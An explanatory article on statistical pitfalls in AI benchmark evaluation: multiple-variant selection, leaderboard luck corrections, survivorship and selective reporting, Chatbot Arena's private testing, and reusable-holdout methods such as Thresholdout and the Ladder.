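Suppose a new variant and a comparison model both take a benchmark of 500 items. Both models solve the same 290 items, and both fail another 110. The new variant alone solves 60, and the comparison model alone solves 40. The new variant therefore scores 70% and the comparison model 66%, a lead of 4 points.

The 400 items on which the models agree don't help to show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 100 items would be equally likely to go to either one. The test statistic, which plays the role of the t-statistic in a backtest, is

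z = (60 − 40) ÷ √(60 + 40) = 2.0

and the one-sided p-value is 0.023. Someone who knew only the two scores would have to treat them as unrelated samples and would get a z of about 1.4. The item-level results give a more sensitive test because they show that the two models mostly succeed and fail on the same items.

A p-value of 0.023 is reasonable evidence if the developer tried only one variant. If this was the best of 27 variants, the Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by 27, giving about 0.62. If the 27 results were independent, the exact corrected p-value would be 1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁷, or about 0.47.

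But the 27 leads can't be independent, because the developer measures all of them against the same comparison model. If that model scored unusually low on these 500 items by chance, all 27 leads are inflated. If the variants resemble each other no more than they resemble the comparison model, sharing that model is enough on its own to give any two leads a correlation of 0.5, and the corrected p-value is about 0.23.

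Variants built from the same model are usually more correlated than that. With a correlation of 0.9, the p-value is about 0.08, and if all 27 variants gave identical answers, it would be the original 0.023. The 4-point lead passes a 5% test only if the correlation is above roughly 0.96.

If the correlation is 0.5 and none of the 27 variants is better than the comparison model, the highest-scoring variant would still lead it by 2.8 points on average. A lead of about 5.5 points would pass the test, so it is still possible to find a better variant among many after the correction.

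### Resampling items instead of days

The developer can avoid guessing the correlation by running White's Reality Check. The steps are the same as for a backtest, except that the computer builds each new benchmark by drawing 500 items at random, allowing repeats, instead of blocks of days. Each drawn item keeps the results of all 27 variants and the comparison model, which preserves the correlations. The p-value is the share of new benchmarks in which the largest recentred lead exceeds 4 points.

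Benchmark items have no order in time, so the test can resample them individually. Items about the same text or program are an exception, and the test should resample them as a group. If the search included broken prompts, Hansen's version of the test is safer, because those prompts can keep the original test from detecting a good variant.

The Holm and BHY adjustments work unchanged because they need only p-values. Cross-validation works better than it does in finance, because a benchmark can be split at random into two equally good tests, while two halves of a price history cover different market conditions. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio's threshold for the best of many trials still makes sense, but its adjustments for skewness and kurtosis are specific to returns.

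Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured how much selection inflates prompt scores. They used two automatic search methods to shortlist prompts for eleven models on the maths and law sections of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, then scored the shortlisted prompts on separate items. The best prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

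Luck accounts for only part of this gap. The reference is a weighted average of the scores of all the shortlisted prompts, and a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 10% more weight, so a prompt that really is better than the rest will also score above the reference. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing the prompt on half of the items and scoring it on the other half, then averaging over repeated splits. The best prompt's score on all the items was 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this average. This difference is a better estimate of the effect of luck, though it may still be slightly too high, because choosing on fewer items will sometimes pick a worse prompt.

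### How ranking inflates the top score

A leaderboard can overstate the best score even if every developer submits only one model, because sorting noisy scores tends to put lucky models at the top. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks from 12 open-source projects. The paper used a snapshot of the leaderboard from 27 February 2026 with 173 entries, each combining a language model with a program that runs it. Two entries using Claude 4.5 Opus were tied for first place at 79.2%, or 396 tasks, and the third entry had solved two fewer.

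To estimate how much luck raised the top score, the researchers drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all the entries on those tasks. The winner of a draw tends to score higher on the drawn tasks than on all 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and multiplied the average by √(268 ÷ 500), because scores on fewer tasks are noisier. The resulting correction of 0.90 points lowers the top score to 78.3%.

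The draws are smaller than the benchmark because, in draws of 500 tasks, small gaps that arose by luck between closely matched entries would count as real differences, and the correction would be too small. In smaller draws, noise outweighs these gaps but not the large gaps between strong and weak entries. White's test avoids this problem by treating every candidate as equal to the baseline, but that would be much too pessimistic for a leaderboard whose entries differ widely in ability.

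The formula for the expected best of many equally good, independent trials gives a correction of almost 5 points for 173 entries with a standard error of 1.8 points. That is too pessimistic, because most of the entries were too weak to reach first place by luck, and the strongest probably tended to solve the same tasks.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. Corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of them. These four examples include both extremes:

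| AI benchmark | Items | Entries | Top score | Corrected score | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The method was checked by splitting each benchmark's items in half 200 times, choosing the leader on one half and rescoring it on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The method can also overcorrect. In a simulation of two models whose true scores were 10 points apart, the better one almost always won, so luck added only about 0.01 points to the winner's score, but the method subtracted 0.18.

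The figure of 0.90 for SWE-bench Verified isn't exact either. A separate check of three ways to resample the tasks gave corrections between 1.12 and 1.20 points. The safest estimate is that luck added about one point to the top score.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven increases were smaller than 0.90 points. We can't conclude that those seven were luck, because the 0.90 figure applies to the leaders of February 2026, and each earlier record was also a winning score with some luck in it, so part of the inflation cancels out when one record replaces another. A developer could test any one increase by comparing the old and new leaders task by task, as in the 500-item example. Thirteen small increases can also add up to far more than a point, even if several mean little individually.

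The order of the leading entries is very uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry in 26.4%. For each entry, the researchers calculated a range of ranks covering at least 80% of the draws, and put entries in the same tier if their ranges shared a rank. The leading tier has 13 of the 173 entries, or 24 if the ranges cover 95%. Entries in the same tier may well differ in ability, but 500 tasks are too few to rank them reliably.

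The snapshot's ranking is also out of date. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares newer models on an index that combines several software benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167, against 164 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Estimating the luck in these scores would require both models' results on each task.

### Survivorship in AI testing

Survivorship bias in AI testing, like data snooping, closely resembles its counterpart in backtests. The simplest case is a dropped run. Suppose an agent attempts 500 items, solves 380 and crashes on 25. Its score is 76% if the tester counts the crashes as failures and 80% if the tester leaves them out. This difference is as large as the lead in the 27-variant example, and it may persist when the test is repeated, because long and difficult items give a program more chances to crash.

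The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of mostly unpublished problems written by mathematicians. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* sets out its rules for failed runs. Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, had 48 private problems at the time. Connection errors kept Gemini 3 Pro from finishing three of them. Epoch AI retried each at least ten times, then marked it as wrong. The model scored 19%, or nine problems, but could have scored as high as 25% if it had finished all three. Counting errors as failures prevents a score from being too high, but may make it too low.

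Epoch AI handled DeepSeek-V3.2 differently because the service hosting it failed very often. Epoch randomly picked 100 problems from the easier tiers and retried each until the model finished. This gives a fair estimate because the choice of problems didn't depend on which runs succeeded, but the smaller sample increases the standard error.

Removing tasks can also bias a score. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which left 41 private ones. Removing a faulty problem makes sense, since a model can lose credit for a correct answer. But if reviewers check the problems that models fail more closely than the others, they will find more of the errors that lower scores than of the errors that raise them.

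This may be a concern for FrontierMath. OpenAI noticed the errors while testing models, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI then had two language models flag suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed the problems one by one. A reader can bound the possible bias by recalculating the score with every removed problem counted as a failure.

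If a leaderboard deletes models that their developers have withdrawn, the average score of the rest will usually be higher than the average for all the models tested, as with a list of mutual funds that leaves out those that closed. The correction for luck in the top score will be too small if close rivals are missing, but missing weak models hardly affect it, because they had almost no chance of winning by luck.

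Developers also choose which results to include in an announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model copes with unfamiliar environments. According to an October 2026 EconoTimes article, the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 99.9% with an adapter for the provider and 62.7% with its own standard program. Both results are real, but comparing the 99.9% with another model's score on the standard program would be misleading. EconoTimes also notes that OpenAI gave no result for GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI may have disliked the result or never run the test.

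Test conditions can affect a score far more than luck does. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI measured about 10% in its own test the following April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. The two tests used 180 and 290 problems, so a gap of 15 points is about four standard errors. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a better program to run the model, more computing power or a different set of problems. The released model also differed from the version OpenAI had tested.

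A list of successes can leave out the failures. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, at a cost of less than $2,000 each, without disclosing how many other problems it had tried. Unreported failures wouldn't make the proofs less valid, but they would change the cost and success rate. If OpenAI had spent $2,000 on each of 100 problems and solved only these ten, each solution would have cost $20,000 on average, and the success rate would have been 10%.

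Forecasting benchmarks can leave out failed companies before any model is tested. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* warns that people who write questions after the events, based on news coverage, will rarely ask about companies that went bankrupt. A model that always predicts survival will then score well. Question writers can avoid this by finalizing the list of companies and the questions before the outcomes are known, and keeping every question.

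### What is easier than in finance, and what is harder

Developers of AI benchmarks can create more data. *SOTA or Luck?* estimates that halving the luck in the top score takes four times as many items. Writing 1,500 more items for a 500-item benchmark is expensive, but an investor with five years of market data would have to wait another fifteen for the same improvement.

New items also provide a holdout. A developer who has picked the best of 27 variants can score that variant and the comparison model once on 500 new items and use the ordinary p-value.

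Testers can also repair a faulty item and run models on it again, while investors can only replay the same historical prices. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch AI regraded the old answers. The other was in the problem itself, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and only two solved it. Limiting the rerun to these models saved effort, but it left weaker models untested on the corrected problem.

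Related items make benchmarks harder to analyse than the 500-item example suggests. SWE-bench Verified has about 42 tasks per project. If a variant's leads on any two tasks from the same project have a correlation of 0.02, the standard error of its average lead rises by about 35%. That would lower the z in the example from 2.0 to 1.5 and raise the p-value to 0.07, before any correction for the 27 variants.

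Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues found that grouping tasks by project made little difference to the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified. The correction was 1.16 points when they resampled whole projects and 1.12 when they resampled individual tasks. However, twelve projects are too few for a precise check, and one of the other benchmarks was more sensitive to the resampling method.

Resampling can't reveal whether a model has trained on the test items, because the resulting lead shows up in every resample, as the lead from future data did in Gencay's cheating strategy. One check is to compare the model's scores on items its developer could see with its scores on items the developer could not. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of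 those 28 and 55% of the other 20. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant, so they give no clear sign that the access helped the model. With only 20 problems held back in Tier 4, the check could easily miss a moderate advantage.

### Small leads and large gains

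On a benchmark as small as Tier 4, even a wide lead can be uncertain. Vellum, a software company, reproduces OpenAI's table for the revised version, which gives GPT-6 Astra 97.6% and Claude Fable 5.1 87.8%, or 40 and 36 of the 41 private problems. In the case most favorable to GPT-6 Astra, it solved every problem that Claude Fable 5.1 did and four more. If the two models were equally good, all four would go to GPT-6 Astra one time in 16, a p-value of 0.06. A lead of almost 10 points is therefore not significant at the 5% level, even without any correction for selection.

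Scores on a few dozen problems can also hide differences between runs. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both.

Combining many runs makes this effect much larger. According to henry, Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. This milestone counts a problem as solved if any model has ever solved it. If models solved a problem in only 5% of independent attempts, they would still have a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% is a better measure of what a single model can do.

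Scores have grown too much over time for selection to explain. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and all models together had solved three problems, according to henry. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives the best score as 6.3%, or three of 48 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the revision can't account for much of the gain. If we count all seven removed problems as failures, GPT-6 Astra still solved 40 of 48, or 83%. Even if the 2025 models would have solved all 12 corrected problems had the errors not been there, they would have solved at most 15 of the 41 remaining problems, or 37%, which is at least 25 fewer than GPT-6 Astra.

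Even with that allowance, the p-value is at most about 0.0000002. It would still be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for 200,000 variants.

OpenAI's exclusive access to some of the problems can't explain most of the gain either, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 without that access.

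## What if the number of tries is hidden, or each try learns from the last?

Few leads could survive a correction for 200,000 variants, so whether most leads hold up depends on the real number of variants, which developers rarely publish. The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings on a chess-like scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

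### The 27 variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests between 243 models. In contests collected from January to March 2025, it identified 27 unreleased models that Meta was testing anonymously before it launched Llama 4. Google had ten such models, and the small company Reka had one. Developers saw their variants' results privately and did not have to publish them. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 variants made one model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

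The model Meta listed on Arena also differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Correcting for the number of variants would not fix this problem, because the score was for a different model.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from choosing the best of many variants, but they report inconsistent results. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. By the formula for the expected best of many trials, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. The simulated gain therefore depends mainly on how much they assumed the variants would differ.

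They also tested the real leaderboard by submitting the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary noise, but picking the better of two identical copies would still overstate the model's score by about 6 points on average. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of slightly more than two standard errors. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

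Arena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with its real data, and that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 13. With 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would score about 22 points too high.

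*Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note on the same dispute, separates luck from real differences between variants. If a developer picks a variant because voters really prefer it, its score isn't inflated, and the note argues that benchmarks are partly meant to find such models. This is correct if the score is taken to measure only voters' preferences, but a variant can win votes through its style or the length of its answers, so the score can mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of general ability.

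Arena also pointed out that people keep voting after a model's release. These later votes work like a holdout, so a score based on them alone has no selection bias. If Arena pools 2,000 of them with 3,000 votes from before the release, a 13-point bias falls to about 8.

Singh and colleagues call the testing policy undisclosed. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, but also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants. It promised too that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

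The later rules go further in some respects. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, treats any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes. For models that appear on the site before launch, developers must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. The October 2026 rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keep both requirements. They still allow several variants, with no fixed limit, and don't require anyone to publish the number. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, had asked for that number and for the scores of the unreleased variants.

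The leaderboard also has a form of survivorship bias. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. A model that stops appearing keeps a rating based on old prompts, while the prompts users write change. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed the ranking of the others. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired.

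### How many hidden variants could a lead withstand?

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, avoid having to guess the number of variants. They calculate how many a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being significant. In their model, measured in standard errors,

variant's score = true ability + √ρ_b × shared luck + √(ρ_w − ρ_b) × family luck + √(1 − ρ_w) × own luck

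Here ρ_w is the correlation between the scores of two sibling variants, and ρ_b is the correlation between the scores of a variant and the comparison model from another developer. Shared luck comes from test items that happen to be easy or hard for every model, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Family luck raises or lowers all the siblings' scores equally. Choosing the best sibling can therefore inflate the score only through the last term, which shrinks as the siblings become more alike.

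The null hypothesis is that none of the *k* variants is truly better than the comparison model. As in White's Reality Check, the worst case is that they all equal it. The chance that the best variant leads by more than *m* is then

average over *G* of 1 − Z((*m* − *G*) ÷ √(1 − ρ_w))^*k*

*G* is the luck shared by all the leads. It combines the siblings' family luck with the comparison model's luck, and has variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. For a given value of *G*, the variants' remaining luck is independent, so the chance that every lead stays below *m* is Z to the power *k*.

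A reader can then increase *k* until the chance exceeds 5%. Repeating this for different values of ρ_w gives a curve. For example, the top model on an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks, led the comparison model by 2.61 standard errors:

| Lowest correlation between any two siblings | Hidden variants the lead can withstand |
|---|---|
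| No assumption (Bonferroni) | 11 |
| 0.42 | 13 |
| 0.56 | 17 |
| 0.69 | 27 |

The row for 0.56 means the lead is still significant if the developer chose from up to 17 variants and every pair had a correlation of at least 0.56. It doesn't mean the developer tried 17. The assumption is about the lowest correlation rather than the average, because one unusual variant among many near-copies gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

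The table is optimistic in that it takes the standard error and ρ_b from the winner's own results, which selection may have distorted. When Yang and Chen allow for this, the lead withstands only eight variants at a correlation of 0.56 and needs a correlation of 0.85 to withstand 27.

Yang and Chen use 27 variants as their reference number because of the Meta case, although that happened on a different leaderboard. If ρ_b is 0.5, the best of 27 variants needs the same lead as the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the siblings are. On the 500-item benchmark from the previous section, that lead is 4.6 to 5.6 points, compared with 3.3 for a single variant.

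### Measuring the right correlation

To use the curve, a reader has to decide how similar the hidden variants might be. They could estimate this by measuring comparable families of public models, but the result depends heavily on how the items are combined.

Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 general knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school maths problems. Two variants' results had a correlation of about 0.94 on MMLU and 0.40 on GSM8K. Pooling all the items gives MMLU 91% of the weight, because it has 91% of the items:

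0.91 × 0.94 + 0.09 × 0.40 ≈ 0.89

But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmark scores gives them equal weight, and the GSM8K score is much noisier because it has fewer items. GSM8K therefore accounts for about 91% of the variance in the average:

0.09 × 0.94 + 0.91 × 0.40 ≈ 0.45

These are close to the paper's figures of 0.90 and 0.46. The lower figure is right for this leaderboard because the developer picks the variant with the highest average, and most of the luck in that average comes from GSM8K. Using 0.90 would make selection look almost harmless. In the example above, the lead would hold up after accounting for 27 variants if the correlation were 0.90, but not if it were 0.46.

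Even 0.46 depends on treating every question as a separate random draw. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and another version of the test might have covered different ones. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects, MMLU contributed more of the variance and the correlation rose to 0.92. The correlation on the ranked score also varied with training method, from 0.81 for variants trained on human preferences to between 0.42 and 0.58 for the other groups. An outsider who doesn't know how Meta trained its 27 variants or how similar they were can't justify one exact number.

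For most adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the number of hidden variants doesn't affect whether the higher-ranked model's lead is significant. Yang and Chen compared 394 pairs of adjacent models from different developers, and in 391 the lead was not significant even if the higher-ranked model's developer had tried only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Leads this small are unsurprising because a list of almost 400 models puts very similar scores next to each other, and they don't show that the first model is no better than the hundredth. Of the three significant leads, only one remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 27 variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after every correction at a correlation of 0.56.

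### When each try learns from the last

The curve assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any results. But developers often test a model, look at the score, change something and test again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the usual corrections are then no longer guaranteed to work, because the later variants depend on the test data.

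*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how badly a correction can fail. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions with secret answers. Someone submits 100 sheets of random answers and sees each sheet's score. They keep the sheets that scored at least 50%, then answer each question by majority vote of those sheets.

Each sheet they keep agrees with the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined sheet should score about 60%, although its author knows nothing about the subject. The best of 100 random sheets would score only about 56%. A Bonferroni correction for all 101 submissions would still give the combined sheet a p-value of about 0.0004. The combined sheet would score 50% on new questions.

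In general, an attack like this can inflate a score in proportion to √(*k* ÷ *n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of items. If the submissions don't depend on earlier scores, the inflation is proportional only to √(log *k* ÷ *n*). Few developers would attack a benchmark deliberately, but anyone who combines the changes that raised the score is doing something similar.

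### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

One remedy is to limit what each score tells the developer. Dwork and colleagues propose a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the holdout. The developer can use a separate training set freely. For each model submitted, the program works as follows:

1. It calculates the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
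2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 point plus some random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A developer whose models do equally well on the training and holdout sets learns almost nothing about the holdout, so they can keep using it. Only models that overfit the training data use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of safe submissions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout if few of them overfit.

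However, the proof requires a very large holdout. Suppose a developer wants 100 answers, all accurate to within 5 points with 95% probability, and a budget of ten. The paper's formula then requires about 55 million items. The formula allows for the worst case, so Thresholdout may work with far fewer, but the guarantee does not cover a benchmark of 500 items.

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler because it protects only the best score so far. If a new submission beats the developer's previous best by more than a set margin, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again, so the developer can't tell a slightly better model from a much worse one.

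With a margin of 1 point, a developer can see at most about 100 improvements, however many models they submit. This limits how many paths their search can take, and Blum and Hardt correct for all of them at once. Their bound on the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, although it shrinks more slowly than usual as the test gets larger.

They also give a version that automatically sets the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new model's score and the previous best. On a 500-task benchmark, a gain of four tasks would appear only if the two models' results differed on fewer than 16 tasks. Many of the small increases in the record on SWE-bench Verified might not have appeared under this rule.

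Blum and Hardt tried their voting attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 secret answers. An ordinary leaderboard soon gave a badly inflated score, while the Ladder's score stayed close to the true one. They then used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a real contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The resulting ranking was almost the same as the one from Kaggle's own system.

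A developer can get around the Ladder by using several accounts, because each account receives its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Anonymous variants that each receive a separate score would create the same problem.

### Scoring the result of a prompt search

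The prompt searches that Zhang and colleagues studied learn from each result. Their method, SIREN, avoids some of the difficulties this causes by freezing the shortlist when the search ends and scoring it on new items, in these steps:

1. Divide the new items at random into two halves.
2. Score every shortlisted prompt on one half, and give higher-scoring prompts slightly more weight.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half.
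4. Repeat with ten random divisions and average the results.
5. Estimate the margin of error with a bootstrap that randomly reweights the items 2,000 times, allowing for each item's effect on both the weights and the final scores.

The guarantee requires a fixed shortlist, independent new items and weights that change smoothly with the scores. It doesn't cover a rule that picks the top prompt, because a single item can change which prompt ranks first. In simulations with nearly tied prompts, the 95% intervals for such a rule contained the true value 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for SIREN's intervals.

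On the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, Zhang and colleagues checked how often each method correctly identified whether a tuned prompt was better or worse than the default. SIREN was right in 167 of 176 cases, compared with 109 for reporting the best prompt's score. But they judged both methods against the expected score of SIREN's own weighted rule, which favours SIREN.

When they judged each method by how well it predicted its own rule's performance on fresh data, the advantage disappeared. Both were right in 165 cases, with average errors of 0.24 points for SIREN and 0.22 for the best prompt's score. On this evidence, luck inflated the best prompt's score by at most about 0.2 points on average, less than the comparison of half-sized tests in the previous section suggested. SIREN's main practical benefit is that it provides a margin of error. It doesn't solve adaptive search on a single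 set of items, because it needs new items. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

### Why old test sets lasted longer than expected

Researchers reused some test sets for years before anyone checked how much harm it had done. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, was an obvious candidate for overfitting. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

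*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that accuracy generally fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. Overfitting should have hurt recent models most, because they were developed with the most knowledge of earlier results, but it didn't. Recht and colleagues found little or no overfitting from reusing the test. The drop in accuracy therefore probably came mostly from differences between the old and new images.

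Kaggle competitions gave similar results. In the contest that Blum and Hardt studied, the top 50 submissions did slightly better on the hidden data than on the public data, a difference that chance could explain. A broader study of Kaggle competitions by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues in 2019 also found less overfitting than theory allowed.

One explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that the models were very similar. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. Testing another similar model, like testing another similar trading strategy, adds little chance of a lucky score.

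ImageNet's 50,000 test images also helped. Even without allowing for similarity between models, a researcher could test about 257,000 models chosen in advance and have a 95% chance that every measured accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the true value. Allowing for similarity raises this number about fourfold, and a stronger assumption about how models share mistakes raises it to about 100 million. The larger number matters for adaptive search because the correction has to cover every model the researcher might have tried if earlier results had been different, and there can be millions.

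Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation. A researcher who uses the test only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last one already follows something like the Ladder. The voting attack needs the scores of many bad submissions, and honest researchers have little reason to use those scores that way.

### Does this hold for language models?

Language models seem to be about as similar to one another as the ImageNet models were. For two ImageNet models of average accuracy, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.5 between language models from different developers, and usually a higher one between models in the same family. Similarity should therefore reduce overfitting for language models too.

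But many of their benchmarks are much smaller. On a 500-item test, ImageNet's 1-point margin becomes 10 points, so reuse could do far more damage before anyone noticed. The worst case is no more likely than for ImageNet, though.

The available checks on unseen items don't show a large effect from reuse alone. Zhang and colleagues found almost no inflation on fresh data, but the search before it had used separate items. Epoch AI's comparison of visible and hidden FrontierMath problems showed no clear effect either. Neither check was nearly as extensive as the ImageNet study, which retested many models on a large new test.

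A developer can also train a model on the kind of question a benchmark asks, which can raise its score more than reusing a fixed test could. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, then tested them on ArenaHard, a benchmark of 500 Arena prompts published by the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
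|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on general knowledge fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human votes. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test without improving on another.

A replication like the one for ImageNet, which tests models on new items from the same source, can show whether developers have overfitted to particular items. It can't show whether they have trained a model to suit the style of the test, because such a model would do well on the new items too.

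Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Private testing gives developers more of Arena's prompts. When Cohere went from one variant on the site to three, the share of prompts it received rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer with 27 variants therefore gets more chances at a lucky score and also learns more about what voters will ask next. A correction for the number of variants accounts only for the extra chances.

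## What should an evaluation report disclose?

Readers can't correct a score for the number of variants tried, or notice that a developer left out failed runs, unless the report gives the numbers. Two audits from November 2026 found that most papers on LLM trading agents don't provide them.

### What trading papers report

In *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers, 75 of which contained a trading test. Before the audit, Zhang fixed the list of papers, the questions to ask about each one, the analysis script and five predictions.

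| What the paper does | Papers | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Deducts no trading costs | 38 | 51% |
| Deducts costs at a flat rate | 30 | 40% |
| Estimates costs from market data | 7 | 9% |
| Controls for what the model learned in training | 21 | 28% |
| Gives a trial count but no adjusted result | 23 | 31% |
| Adjusts a result for multiple trials | 7 | 9% |
| Combines deducted costs, a training control and a trial count | 5 | 7% |

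The median test lasted 12 months, and a quarter of the papers that stated a length tested for six months or less.

Only ten of the 23 trial counts in the table give the number of candidates, which a correction requires. The other 13 give only the number of times the researchers repeated one configuration with different random seeds. The ten papers that count candidates and the seven with an adjusted result make 17 of the 75 (23%) that disclosed their search or corrected for it.

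Three of Zhang's five predictions failed. One was that fewer than 10% of papers would report how many configurations they tried, and fewer than 5% would adjust for it. The other two were that papers with longer tests, and papers that deducted costs, would report lower Sharpe ratios. Only 13 papers gave a usable ratio in the abstract or conclusion, which is too few to settle either question. The median was 1.62 for the 11 papers that deducted costs and 3.46 for the two that didn't, but two papers are too few for a meaningful comparison.

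Zhang also reports that 98% of the 51 papers whose test might overlap with the model's training data did nothing to control for it. This figure is high partly because the 51 exclude papers known to have tested after the training cutoff, which is one of the controls. The 28% in the table is a better guide to how common such controls are.

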